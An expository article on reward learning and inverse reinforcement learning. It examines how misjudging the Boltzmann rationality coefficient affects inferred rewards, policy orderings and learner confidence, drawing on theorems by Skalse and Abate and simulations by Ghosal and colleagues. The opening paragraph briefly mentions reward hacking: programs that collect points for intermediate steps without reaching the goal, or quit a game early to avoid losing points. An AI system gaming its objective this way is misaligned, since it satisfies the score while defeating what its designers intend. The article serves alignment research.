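# What happens when a reward learner misjudges how rational people are

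## What does the rationality coefficient do, and what does it mean to get it wrong?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program works out what a person wants from what the person does. The usual alternative, in which a designer writes the objective as a score for the program to maximise, goes wrong surprisingly often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions programs that collected points for intermediate steps without reaching the goal, and programs that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

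People can give evidence of what they want through many types of feedback. They might demonstrate a task, pick the better of two attempts, push a robot's arm off its course, or hit the emergency stop. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that all of these can be described as choosing one option from a set. In their example, a robot crosses a room with a rug in it. If the person prefers a path around the rug to a path across it, and both paths end at the goal, the learner finds out something about the rug but nothing about the goal. A demonstration is a choice from every path the person could have taken, including paths that never reach the goal, so it carries information about the goal too. Even switching the robot off is a choice, because the person could have left it running. Researchers call inferring a reward from behaviour, such as demonstrations,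 inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward to behaviour.

To infer people's values from their choices, the learner needs a model of how values lead to choices. Most learners assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, and a number called the rationality coefficient sets how much more often. They don't use the simplest model, in which people always choose the best option, because a single mistake would then rule out the person's true values.

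### Rewards, policies and Q-values

A reward function gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person values it. If the person chooses once from a short list, the reward function is just a list of numbers. Most of the research deals with sequential problems, in which each action changes the situation the person faces next. These problems are usually described as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process consists of a set of situations (states), a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

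A policy is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in every situation. Its expected return is the total discounted reward it earns on average. A policy with the highest expected return is optimal, and the policy ordering is the ranking of all policies by expected return. Two reward functions can share an optimal policy but rank the other policies differently, so getting the policy ordering right is a stricter test than getting the optimal policy right.

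The Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward a person can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and someone can have either 1 point now and nothing later, or nothing now and 2 points at the next step. The Q-values of these two options are 1 and $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$.

### The Boltzmann formula

A person is Boltzmann-rational if the probability of choosing an option $c$ from a set $C$ is

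$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward function and $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. At $\beta = 0$ every option is equally likely, whatever it is worth. As $\beta$ grows, the probability piles up on the best option. With only two options the formula reduces to a logistic curve in the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B)))}.$$

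*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the standard form for training language models on people's preferences between two answers to the same prompt.

In a sequential problem, the Q-value replaces the reward, so the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))$. In the example with the delayed points, a person with $\beta = 1$ waits for the 2 points 69% of the time, and a person with $\beta = 2$ does so 83% of the time. Some researchers use a "soft" Q-value instead of $Q^*$, which assumes the person will keep choosing noisily later and adds a bonus for randomness.

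Kaufmann and colleagues describe one justification for the exponentials in the Boltzmann formula: people perceive the value of each option with some random error, then pick whichever looks best. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the result is exactly the Boltzmann formula. Jeon and colleagues instead derive the formula by assuming that a person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best option. Of all the choice probabilities that fit this description, the Boltzmann ones are the most random, and a wider margin means a lower $\beta$.

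*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls the model a form of noisy optimality. For any $\beta$ above 0, the best option is also the most likely choice, so the model cannot represent a person who reliably errs in one direction. Horter and colleagues cite a famous example of such an error. After reading a description of an outspoken philosophy graduate called Linda, most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. The model cannot produce this majority for the wrong answer with any positive coefficient.

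Notation and terminology for the coefficient vary between papers. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir wrote it as $\alpha$, described it as the degree of confidence in an expert's ability to choose well, and called $1/\alpha$ the temperature, as in physics, where a higher temperature means more disorder. Skalse and Abate call $\beta$ itself a temperature. A "high temperature" can therefore mean a very erratic person or a very reliable one, depending on the paper. Many papers leave the coefficient out, which amounts to setting it to 1.

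Setting $\beta = 1$ assumes that people choose with a particular reliability when one option is better by one unit of reward. This assumption changes with the unit. If rewards are measured in cents instead of dollars, every reward is a hundred times larger, so the same person's $\beta$ must be a hundred times smaller to give the same choice probabilities.

### Working back from choices to rewards

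A learner that uses Bayes' rule starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible reward function before it has any evidence. It then multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed choices under each reward function:

$$P(r \mid \text{choices}) \propto P(\text{choices} \mid r, \hat\beta)\; P(r).$$

The result is the posterior, the learner's probabilities over reward functions given the data. Computing it exactly is often infeasible, so many learners instead use the maximum likelihood estimate, the single reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. This is usual when the reward function is a neural network.

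The assumed coefficient, $\hat\beta$, is the value the learner uses, and the true coefficient, $\beta^*$, is the value that describes the person. Misspecification is any mismatch between the learner's model of the person and how the person behaves. A gap between $\hat\beta$ and $\beta^*$ is about the simplest kind, because the formula is right and only one number in it is wrong.

Take two options, A and B, where A is worth exactly 1 more than B. A person with a coefficient of 0.5 chooses A 62% of the time, and the share rises to 73% at a coefficient of 1 and 88% at 2. Now run this backwards. A learner watches someone choose A in 73% of a very large number of trials. Solving the logistic formula for the difference in reward gives

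$$r(A) - r(B) = \frac{1}{\hat\beta} \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx \frac{1}{\hat\beta}.$$

The estimate depends entirely on the coefficient the learner assumes.

| Coefficient | How often a person with this coefficient chooses A (true gap 1) | Gap a learner infers from a 73% share if it assumes this coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 2 |
| 1 | 73% | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.5 |

Overestimating the coefficient shrinks the inferred gap between A and B. If the learner assumes the person chooses very reliably, then 27% of choices going to B can only mean that A and B are nearly equally good. Underestimating the coefficient stretches the gap, because an erratic person would need a strong preference to choose A 73% of the time. In general, the learner infers the true gap multiplied by $\beta^*/\hat\beta$. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains the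 same result for a family of sequential problems. In these problems, an expert who is more or less random than the learner expects looks just like an expert with a rescaled reward, provided the rescaled reward stays within the range the learner allows.

More data of the same kind does not help. After a million trials the share is still 73%, and the learner that assumes $\hat\beta = 2$ still gives an estimate of 0.5. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) point out in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a highly rational player in a low-stakes game from a highly irrational player in a high-stakes one. Other information is needed to set the scale. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, used a calibration phase in which people give feedback according to a reward function that the experimenter already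 knows, so the coefficient is the only unknown.

Most researchers pick a value for $\beta$. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current Bayesian methods require the designer to specify it. Horter and colleagues report that preference training for language models typically uses one fixed value for every annotator and comparison. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the equivalent parameter as known, "following a common convention in the literature".

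### Three kinds of damage

Whether a wrong coefficient matters depends on what the learner is used for. The error could make the learner's confidence less accurate, worsen its ranking of options and policies, or reduce the reward it earns when it acts.

A learner's confidence depends on how widely its posterior spreads over reward functions. Suppose a learner begins with equal probabilities for two reward functions, one in which A is better by 1 and one in which B is better by 1. The person prefers A but chooses B once by mistake. A learner with $\hat\beta = 0.5$ now gives 62% to the wrong reward function, and a learner with $\hat\beta = 2$ gives it 88%, because the same choice counts as stronger evidence when $\hat\beta$ is higher. (The percentages match the ones in the table because the calculation is the same.)

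A learner can rank options correctly even when its reward estimates are wrong. With the 73% share, every learner in the table puts A above B. Ranking policies is harder, because a policy can lead to a mix of outcomes. Given three options, one policy might always deliver the middle one while another gives an even chance of the best or the worst. Which policy is better depends on how the gap between best and middle compares with the gap between middle and worst, so a learner could order the three options correctly and still rank the policies wrongly.

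Another measure is policy loss, or regret, which is the reward the learner gives up by acting on what it learned. It equals the expected return of the best policy minus that of the policy the learner adopts, both under the true reward function. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner minimises its expected policy loss by averaging the reward functions in its posterior and following the optimal policy for the average. Ghosal and colleagues measure regret for a learner that acts this way. Mistakes in ranking low-ranked policies add nothing to the loss if the learner never adopts them, and confusing two nearly equal policies at the top adds very little.

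The numerical distance between the learned rewards and the true ones is a poor guide to whether the learner will recommend the right choice, as Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. A reward function that gives A 0.001 and B 0 is numerically very close to one that gives A 0 and B 0.001, yet the two recommend opposite choices. A learner that infers a gap of 2 between A and B when the true gap is 1 is much further off numerically, but it still recommends the right choice.

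### The puzzle

Skalse and Abate proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that a learner using the Boltzmann model recovers the correct policy ordering even if its rationality coefficient, $\beta$, is wrong. In their 2024 work on sensitivity, they restate the result as robustness to "arbitrary misspecification" of $\beta$. The coefficient is unusual in this respect, since the same work shows that arbitrarily small errors in the discount rate or the transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the learned reward function.

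Ghosal and colleagues, on the other hand, ran simulations and found that overestimating human rationality "can have dire effects on reward learning accuracy and regret". Human bias cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the harm appears even when the simulated people follow the Boltzmann model exactly. The harm also doesn't require a large or exotic environment, since the simulations used small grids of coloured cells.

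Newer work also points both ways. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists a wrong coefficient among its limitations because it may harm both the recovered reward and performance on the target task. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which fits reward models to the actions of language models, reports that trying several values of $\beta$ changed the scale of the learned values but not the qualitative finding. The two-option example seems to favour the theorem, since a learner that is wrong by a factor of two in either direction still prefers A. But Ghosal and colleagues did find reason to worry, which suggests that a wrong coefficient can do more harm than this example shows.

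## When does the error cancel out?

In the two-option example, a wrong coefficient changed the size of the gap between A and B but not its sign. The same happens in a sequential problem with any number of states and actions, and a few lines of algebra show why.

### Rescaling a sequential problem

The Q-value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best action at the next step. With $s'$ for the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the states the action might lead to, this is

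$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

Each reward function has exactly one set of Q-values that satisfies this equation everywhere. Now multiply both sides by a positive number $c$. It can move inside the average. It can also move inside the maximum, because multiplying every option by the same positive number doesn't change which one is best:

$$c\,Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[c\,R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} c\,Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

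This is the original equation again, but for the reward function $cR$. So the Q-values of $cR$ are $c$ times the Q-values of $R$. (A negative $c$ would not work, since it would turn the best action into the worst.)

The Boltzmann formula contains the coefficient and the Q-values only as a product. Suppose a person has coefficient $\beta^*$ and reward function $R$, and the learner assumes $\hat\beta$. The learner can predict the person's behaviour perfectly by attributing to them the reward function $(\beta^*/\hat\beta)R$, because

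$$\hat\beta \cdot \frac{\beta^*}{\hat\beta}\, Q^*(s,a) = \beta^*\, Q^*(s,a).$$

In the earlier choice between 1 point now and 2 points a step later, the Q-values were 1 and 1.8, and a person with a coefficient of 1 waited 69% of the time. A learner that assumes a coefficient of 2 can explain this with rewards of 0.5 and 1. The Q-values are then 0.5 and 0.9, and the doubled coefficient exactly offsets the halved difference between them.

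The rescaled reward function also ranks every policy correctly. A policy's expected return is an expected discounted sum of rewards, so multiplying the rewards by $c$ multiplies every return by $c$. If two policies have true returns of 10 and 8, a learner whose rewards are half the true size estimates returns of 5 and 4.

The argument also works for the other standard model of noisy behaviour, maximum causal entropy. Entropy measures how random a choice is: it is 0 for a certain choice and $\ln n$ for an even choice among $n$ options. In this model the person follows the policy that maximises

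$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha\, H(\pi(s_t))\big)\right],$$

where $H$ is the entropy and the weight $\alpha$ sets how much randomness counts. A larger $\alpha$ means a more random person, so $\alpha$ plays the role of $1/\beta$. Skalse and Abate suggest one reason to model people this way, which is that people with limited ability to plan tend to avoid strategies that are sensitive to mistakes. They might take a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections to miss.

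Multiplying both $R$ and $\alpha$ by $c$ multiplies the whole objective by $c$, which leaves the best policy unchanged. A person with weight $\alpha^*$ and reward function $R$ therefore behaves exactly like a person with weight $\hat\alpha$ and reward function $(\hat\alpha/\alpha^*)R$. Here too, the learner can fit the behaviour with a rescaled copy of the true reward function.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

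The algebra shows that a rescaled copy of the true reward function fits the data, but the learner might not find that copy, since other reward functions might fit equally well and rank policies differently. Skalse and Abate dealt with this in 2023 by working out all the reward functions that fit.

A behavioural model is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The person behaves according to some function $g$, and the learner assumes a function $f$. If the person's true reward function is $R$, then with unlimited data the learner learns the policy $g(R)$ exactly and settles on some reward function $R'$ for which $f(R') = g(R)$.

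Two kinds of change to a reward function make no difference to a Boltzmann-rational person. One is potential shaping, which gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

For example, with a discount rate of 0.9, someone could pay the person 0.9 for entering a room and charge them 1 at the next step, whatever they do there. On entry, the later charge is discounted to 0.9, so it cancels the payment. The other change redistributes reward among an action's possible outcomes. If an action is equally likely to lead to either of two rooms, paying 1 for each room has the same average as paying 2 for one and nothing for the other.

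A short calculation shows why the list ends there. In each state, the ratio between two choice probabilities reveals the difference between two Q-values. The behaviour therefore fixes each action's advantage $A^*(s,a)$, which is its Q-value minus the best Q-value in that state. It leaves open how good each state is overall. Any assignment of values $V(s)$ to states is consistent with the behaviour if the average reward for each action is

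$$A^*(s,a) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

Switching from one $V$ to another amounts to potential shaping, and redistribution covers every change that keeps the average reward the same. Skalse and Abate prove that the same two changes, and no others, leave a maximum causal entropy policy unchanged.

By Skalse and Abate's Theorem 2.6, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if one can be turned into the other through potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant.

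The proof starts from the fact that a policy's expected return is a sum of rewards, weighted by the discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. Returns are therefore linear in these visit counts. Two linear functions that put all the possible visit counts in the same order must be related by $J_1 = aJ_2 + b$ with $a$ positive, where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two reward functions. Multiplying the rewards by a constant accounts for $a$, and shaping accounts for $b$. Any remaining difference between the reward functions has no effect on returns, and a dimension count shows that shaping and redistribution produce all such differences. The ordering determines returns up to $a$ and $b$ because it covers every gamble. In the earlier example with three options, comparing the middle one with all possible mixtures of the best and the worst shows where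 its value lies between theirs.

So rescaling changes the person's behaviour, while shaping and redistribution don't, but none of the three changes the ordering.

### Which mistakes the learner can afford

Skalse and Abate consider two standards for a good enough reward function: it has the same optimal policies as the true one, or it has the same policy ordering. Relative to either standard, they count $f$ as robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

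- Whenever $f(R') = g(R)$, the reward functions $R'$ and $R$ are equivalent by the chosen standard.
- Every policy that $g$ can produce is one that $f$ can produce, so the learner never sees behaviour that its model rules out.
- The learner would meet the standard if its model were correct.
- The functions $f$ and $g$ are different, since otherwise there is no misspecification.

They then prove a key lemma. If a learner based on $f$ would meet the standard with a correct model, then $f$ is robust to misspecification with exactly the functions $g$ that you get by making a harmless change to the reward function and then applying $f$.

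One can therefore find the errors the Boltzmann model tolerates by making each harmless change to the reward and seeing what behaviour results. Theorem 2.6 lists the changes that are harmless for the policy ordering. Shaping and redistribution don't change Boltzmann behaviour, and multiplying the reward by $c$ has the same effect as multiplying the person's coefficient by $c$. Theorem 3.2 therefore states that the Boltzmann model recovers the correct policy ordering if its coefficient is wrong by any amount, but tolerates no other error. Theorem 3.4 is the same result for maximum causal entropy and its weight $\alpha$, with the same proof.

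The constant $c$ may differ from one reward function to the next, so the person's coefficient may depend on what they value. For example, someone who cares intensely about the outcome might have a coefficient of 3, and someone who barely cares might have a coefficient of 0.5. Even if the learner's model leaves out this pattern, the learner infers a positive multiple of the observed person's reward function.

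In the 2023 version of the theorem, the learner's assumed coefficient may depend on the reward function as well. Skalse and Abate held it constant when they restated the theorem in 2024, and this restriction is necessary. A learner that assumed a coefficient inversely proportional to the size of the reward function would expect the same behaviour from $R$ and $2R$, so rescaling the reward could not help it account for a person who was noisier than it assumed.

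A learner that only needs the optimal policies can tolerate many more errors in its model of the person. By Theorem 3.1, the Boltzmann model recovers these policies if the person takes every action with some positive probability and the most likely actions in each state are the optimal ones, whatever the exact probabilities are. This works because the Boltzmann model can reproduce any policy that gives every action a positive probability, so the learner always finds a perfect fit, and in that fit the most likely actions are the best ones. Someone who is more reliable in familiar rooms than in unfamiliar ones meets this condition. The learner will get their optimal policies right, but it may rank the other policies wrongly. Skalse and Abate add that most sensible algorithms should also cope with a person who never takes some actions, by treating those actions as very unlikely.

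Maximum causal entropy does not meet the condition. For example, one door might lead to a room with one option worth 1 and nine terrible ones, and a second door to a room with ten options worth 0.9 each. The first door is better for anyone who chooses optimally. But a person who maximises causal entropy with $\alpha = 1$ takes the second door about 90% of the time (ignoring discounting), because its ten equally good options allow more randomness. A learner using the Boltzmann model would conclude that the second door is better. Choosing the wrong one of these two noise models can therefore do more harm than choosing the wrong coefficient within either.

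The model in which people always act optimally is the most fragile of the three. By Theorem 3.3, it tolerates no misspecification. Here the learner observes a set of optimal actions in each state. There are finitely many such sets but infinitely many policy orderings, so the observations can't determine the ordering even if the model is correct. (In 2024, Skalse and Abate noted the one exception, a problem with a single state and two actions.) The observations do determine the optimal policies, but if the person deviates from the model under even one reward function, the learner sees a different set of actions and infers different optimal policies.

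In the Boltzmann model, choice probabilities reveal the scale of the reward, but the ordering of policies doesn't depend on scale. An error in the coefficient distorts only the inferred scale, so the learner still ranks policies correctly. Skalse and Abate expect many other models to have a harmless parameter of this kind. They argue that if a model's predictions changed smoothly with the reward function but didn't depend on its scale, one could shrink any reward function towards zero without changing the predicted behaviour. Every reward function would then have to produce the same behaviour as a reward of zero. A useful smooth model must therefore respond to scale, at least for small rewards, and a parameter that only changes the scale will be harmless.

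### Measuring how far off a reward function is

A test that reward functions either pass or fail can't distinguish a small error from a large one. The 2024 papers therefore measure the distance between reward functions with a metric called STARC, short for "standardised reward comparison". The version in Skalse and Abate's work on sensitivity takes three steps:

1. Of all the reward functions that differ from $R$ only by potential shaping and redistribution, take the shortest, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared rewards. Call it $c(R)$.
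2. Divide $c(R)$ by its own length to get $s(R)$, which has length 1. (If $c(R)$ is zero everywhere, leave it alone.)
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results:

$$d(R_1,R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s(R_1) - s(R_2)\rVert_2.$$

The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that makes all policies equally good is at distance 0.5 from every reward function that doesn't.

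Suppose someone chooses once among three options worth 0, 1 and 2. Shaping can only add the same constant to all three, so subtracting the average gives the shortest version, −1, 0 and 1. Dividing by the length gives roughly −0.71, 0 and 0.71. The rewards 0, 3 and 6 lead to the same three numbers, so their distance from the original is 0. The rewards 0, 1.8 and 2 are at a distance of about 0.21, even though they put the options in the same order. This is because the middle option is exactly as good as an even gamble between the best and the worst under the original rewards, but much better than that gamble under 0, 1.8 and 2.

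STARC is useful because it limits policy loss. Suppose the learned reward function $R_2$ ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as policy $\pi_1$, and the learner switches from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$. The true reward lost by switching is at most

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) \cdot d(R_1,R_2),$$

where $J_1$ is the expected return under the true reward function $R_1$ and $U$ is a constant that depends on the environment. Skalse and Abate also prove a matching lower bound, so that a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss.

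By this measure, a wrong coefficient causes no error. Skalse and Abate show that the distance between the learned and true reward functions is exactly 0 for any pair of coefficients, and likewise for any pair of weights $\alpha$. The policy loss is then also 0.

The second step of the calculation discards the scale of the reward function, which is the only thing a wrong coefficient changes. The result could hardly have come out differently, so it doesn't independently confirm the 2023 theorem. Discarding the scale is reasonable if the learner will only maximise the learned reward, because the same policy is best for both $R$ and $2R$.

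### What the cancellation depends on

The guarantee that the error cancels out relies on four conditions: the learner considers rescaled copies of the true reward function, one rationality coefficient describes all the data, the scale of the reward doesn't matter for its use, and the data are unlimited.

Practical learners often fail the first condition because they rarely consider every possible reward function. They might consider only weighted sums of a few features, or only rewards between −1 and 1. Skalse and Abate address such restrictions in Theorem 4.1. They show that if $f$ is robust to $g$ on a restricted set, and $f$ meets the standard on the full set when $f$ is correct, then $f$ is also robust on the full set to some function that agrees with $g$ on the restricted one. Conversely, if $f$ is robust to $g$ on the full set, it is robust to $g$ on any restricted set, unless $f$ and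 $g$ coincide there. Skalse and Abate conclude that a restriction does "not change the problem in any significant way".

The second half is false as stated, as the two-option example shows. Suppose the learner considers only two reward functions, one in which A is better by 1 and one in which B is better by 1. It assumes a coefficient of 2, so it expects the person to choose A 88% of the time under the first and 12% under the second. The person's coefficient is actually 1, and they choose A 73% of the time. With the full set of reward functions, the learner would infer that A is better by 0.5, but neither of its two candidates fits. The paper's definition of robustness on a restricted set requires that $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can, and this example violates that requirement. In the proof, this half is called straightforward and the requirement isn't checked.

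Under any restriction, a reward function in the set that fits the behaviour exactly still ranks the policies in the set's environment correctly. But a restricted set may not contain an exact fit. Skalse and Abate's 2024 version includes the missing requirement that the harmless change must turn every reward function in the set into another member of the set. If the coefficient is wrong, then for each $R$ in the set, the set must also contain $(\beta^*/\hat\beta)R$, or a version of it that differs only by shaping and redistribution.

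Weighted sums of features pass this test if the weights can take any value, because doubling all the weights doubles the reward. They can fail it if the learner fixes the length of the weight vector, as in the two-option example. If the size of rewards is capped, the direction of the error matters. Overestimating the coefficient shrinks the inferred rewards, so they stay under the cap, but underestimating it enlarges them and may push them over. If no candidate reward fits exactly, the theorems don't determine what the learner will do. With the two candidates above, it would choose the closer one and still correctly prefer A, but in larger problems the closest candidate can rank policies wrongly.

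The second condition is that the person's coefficient can depend on their reward function but not on anything that varies within the data. If they are more reliable in some states than in others, or with one type of feedback than with another, different parts of the data require different rescalings. Even if one reward function satisfies them all, it is generally not a rescaled copy of the true one.

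The third condition is that the scale of the reward must not matter after learning. Scale does matter if the calculation includes anything else in fixed units, such as a cost in dollars or a penalty for changing behaviour. Skalse and Abate's framework can cover such cases by replacing "same policy ordering" with "same result in the intended use". Suppose the learner will use the reward function to compute a maximum causal entropy policy with a fixed weight $\alpha$, instead of an optimal policy. Doubling the reward now makes the resulting policy less random. Two reward functions give the same result only if they differ by shaping and redistribution, which are exactly the changes that leave Boltzmann behaviour the same. The Boltzmann model therefore identifies the reward function only as precisely as this use requires. By the same reasoning as for the optimality model earlier, it tolerates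 no misspecification, not even of the coefficient.

A rescaled copy of the true reward function ranks policies correctly in every environment. Shaping and redistribution are harmless only for a particular discount rate and particular transition probabilities, so the learned reward may fail in a new environment. This problem is separate from misjudging rationality, because Skalse and Abate show that it can happen even if the learner knows the coefficient exactly.

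Some learners don't need the last condition, unlimited data. Any set of choices has the same probability under reward function $R$ and coefficient $\hat\beta$ as under $(\hat\beta/\beta^*)R$ and coefficient $\beta^*$. If the learner considers all rescaled copies and a maximum likelihood estimate exists, the estimate under the wrong coefficient is therefore $\beta^*/\hat\beta$ times the estimate under the right one. A small sample may mislead learners using either coefficient, but it misleads them in the same way, so they rank every policy identically. Bayesian learners may rank policies differently, because their prior usually makes some scales more probable than others.

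## How does the error change the learner's confidence, and when does that cost anything?

A wrong rationality coefficient cancels out when the learner can compensate by rescaling the reward. Many learners can't, because their prior fixes the scale of the reward or favours some scales over others. The learner then gives each of the person's choices too much or too little weight, and becomes overconfident or underconfident in its conclusions.

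### The weight of one choice

Return to the learner that starts with equal probabilities for two reward functions, one in which A is better by 1 and one in which B is. A choice of A is $e^{\hat\beta}$ times as probable under the first as under the second. Each choice of A therefore multiplies the odds that A is better by $e^{\hat\beta}$, and each choice of B divides them by the same number. After $n_A$ choices of A and $n_B$ choices of B,

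$$\ln \frac{P(\text{A is better})}{P(\text{B is better})} = \hat\beta\,(n_A - n_B).$$

For any positive assumed coefficient, the learner favours whichever option the person has chosen more often, and the coefficient only sets how strongly. A learner that assumes 5 when the true coefficient is 0.5 counts every choice as if it were ten. A learner that assumes 0 ignores the choices and keeps its prior.

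A person with a coefficient of 0.5 picks the better option 62% of the time. In five choices, they pick it no more than twice about 28% of the time, so small samples often favor the wrong reward function. After two correct choices and three mistakes, a learner with the right coefficient still gives the true reward function a probability of 0.38, while a learner that assumes a coefficient of 5 gives it 0.007.

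The table shows how sure each learner is of the option it favours, for every way five choices can split.

| Split of the five choices | How often it happens | Confidence if β̂ = 0.1 | Confidence if β̂ = 0.5 (correct) | Confidence if β̂ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 55% | 52% | 62% | 99.3% |
| 4 to 1 | 35% | 57% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 5 to 0 | 10% | 62% | 92% | over 99.9% |

The confidence in the β̂ = 0.5 column is accurate. When the choices split 3 to 2, the more popular option is the better one 62% of the time, so the learner with β̂ = 5 is 99.3% sure of that option but wrong 38% of the time.

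Averaged over all samples of five, the overconfident learner gives the truth a higher probability than the learner with the right coefficient does, 72% against 62%. This happens because most small samples favor the truth, and the overconfident learner becomes almost certain of whichever answer its sample favors. In the 28% of samples that favor the wrong answer, it is almost certain of that answer instead.

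### When confidence changes the decision

If the learner only has to pick A or B, its confidence makes no difference. All three learners in the table pick the same option every time, so they lose the same amount.

The learner can now bet on its favoured option or decline to bet. It gains 1 if it is right and loses 3 if it is wrong, so the bet is worth taking if the learner is right more than 75% of the time.

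After a 3 to 2 split, the learner that assumes a coefficient of 5 takes the bet. It is right only 62% of the time, so the bet is worth $0.6225 - 3 \times 0.3775 \approx -0.51$ on average, and the learner with the correct coefficient declines it. After a 4 to 1 split, the bet is worth $0.8176 - 3 \times 0.1824 \approx 0.27$ on average, but the learner that assumes 0.1 is only 57% sure and declines.

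Each round has five choices, then one chance to bet. Over many rounds, the learner with the right coefficient gains an average of 0.16 per round. The overconfident learner always bets and loses an average of 0.12 per round. The underconfident learner never bets, even after a 5 to 0 split, so it gains nothing.

A moderate error does no harm here. The learner bets if its assumed coefficient times the lead is above $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. It should bet when the lead is 3 or 5 but not when it is 1, and it will do so with any assumed coefficient between 0.37 and 1.10. A learner that assumes 1 overestimates the person's coefficient by a factor of two and is too confident after every split, but it still places the right bets.

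The stakes also determine which error is worse. If a wrong bet loses 2 instead of 3, the learner with the right coefficient gains 0.24 per round and the overconfident one gains 0.16. The underconfident learner still never bets, so it gains nothing and now does worst. Overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence when mistakes are much worse than missed opportunities, and less harm otherwise.

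More data reduces both losses. After 100 choices, the majority favors the worse option less than 1% of the time, and the learner that assumes 0.1 is confident enough to bet about nine times in ten. More data helps this much because the learner already knows that the gap between A and B is 1 and only has to learn which is better.

The learner's confidence matters only when some option, such as declining, asking another question or taking a safe route, becomes more or less attractive as that confidence grows. Bajgar and colleagues give an example of a safe route. Their learner knows the reward of every tile in a small grid except one, and sees a single demonstration that goes around the unknown tile. The shortcut across the tile has an estimated value of 8.0, and the detour has a value of 5.2. A learner that maximises the average takes the shortcut. A cautious learner, which subtracts two standard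 deviations from the unknown reward, values the shortcut at only 2.7 and takes the detour. If a wrong coefficient halved the spread of the posterior without moving its average, the cautious learner would value the shortcut at about 5.35 and take it.

### Three propositions about overestimating

Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain why overestimating the coefficient did more harm than underestimating it in their simulations. They measure confidence by the entropy of the posterior. With two reward functions, the entropy is 1 bit if they are equally likely and 0 if the learner is certain. After a 3 to 2 split, the entropy is 0.96 bits for the learner with the right coefficient and 0.06 bits for the one that assumes a coefficient of 5.

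The measure comes from Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, who compare a learner's entropy with that of an ideal learner whose model of the person is correct. A learner with less entropy than the ideal one is overconfident, and a learner with more is too cautious. Jonnavittula and Losey apply this to a different mistake, misjudging what a person is able to do. In their example, someone steering a robot arm can't keep the cup of coffee it carries upright. A robot that thinks the person could have done so concludes that they wanted to spill the coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, in the worst case, overestimating people's abilities makes the robot certain of the wrong reward function, and underestimating them prevents it from learning anything.

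Extreme errors in the rationality coefficient have similar effects after a few choices. But random slips tend to average out over more demonstrations, while a person who can't hold a cup level spills every time. More of those demonstrations only strengthen the robot's wrong conclusion about what the person wants.

#### Proposition 1: an optimal person

Ghosal and colleagues' first proposition is that if the person always chooses the best option, the true reward function is a maximum likelihood estimate for any assumed coefficient $\hat\beta$. This would make it fairly safe to underestimate how rational a reliable person is. The proof maximises $\exp(\hat\beta\, r(c_h))$ over reward functions $r$, where $c_h$ is the option the person chose. But it leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which is the sum of the exponentials for all the options and also depends on $r$.

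The proposition is false without further conditions. Suppose A is better than B by 1, the person chooses A, and the learner assumes a rationality coefficient of 1. The true reward function gives this choice a probability of 73%, but doubling the rewards raises it to 88%. Scaling the rewards up further always improves the fit, so if the learner considers every scale, no maximum likelihood estimate exists.

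The proposition still fails when rewards are capped. Suppose three options are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, and every reward function must stay between 0 and 1. With a coefficient of 1, the true rewards give the best option a probability of 44%. The rewards 1, 0 and 0 give it 58%, although they wrongly make the second option worthless.

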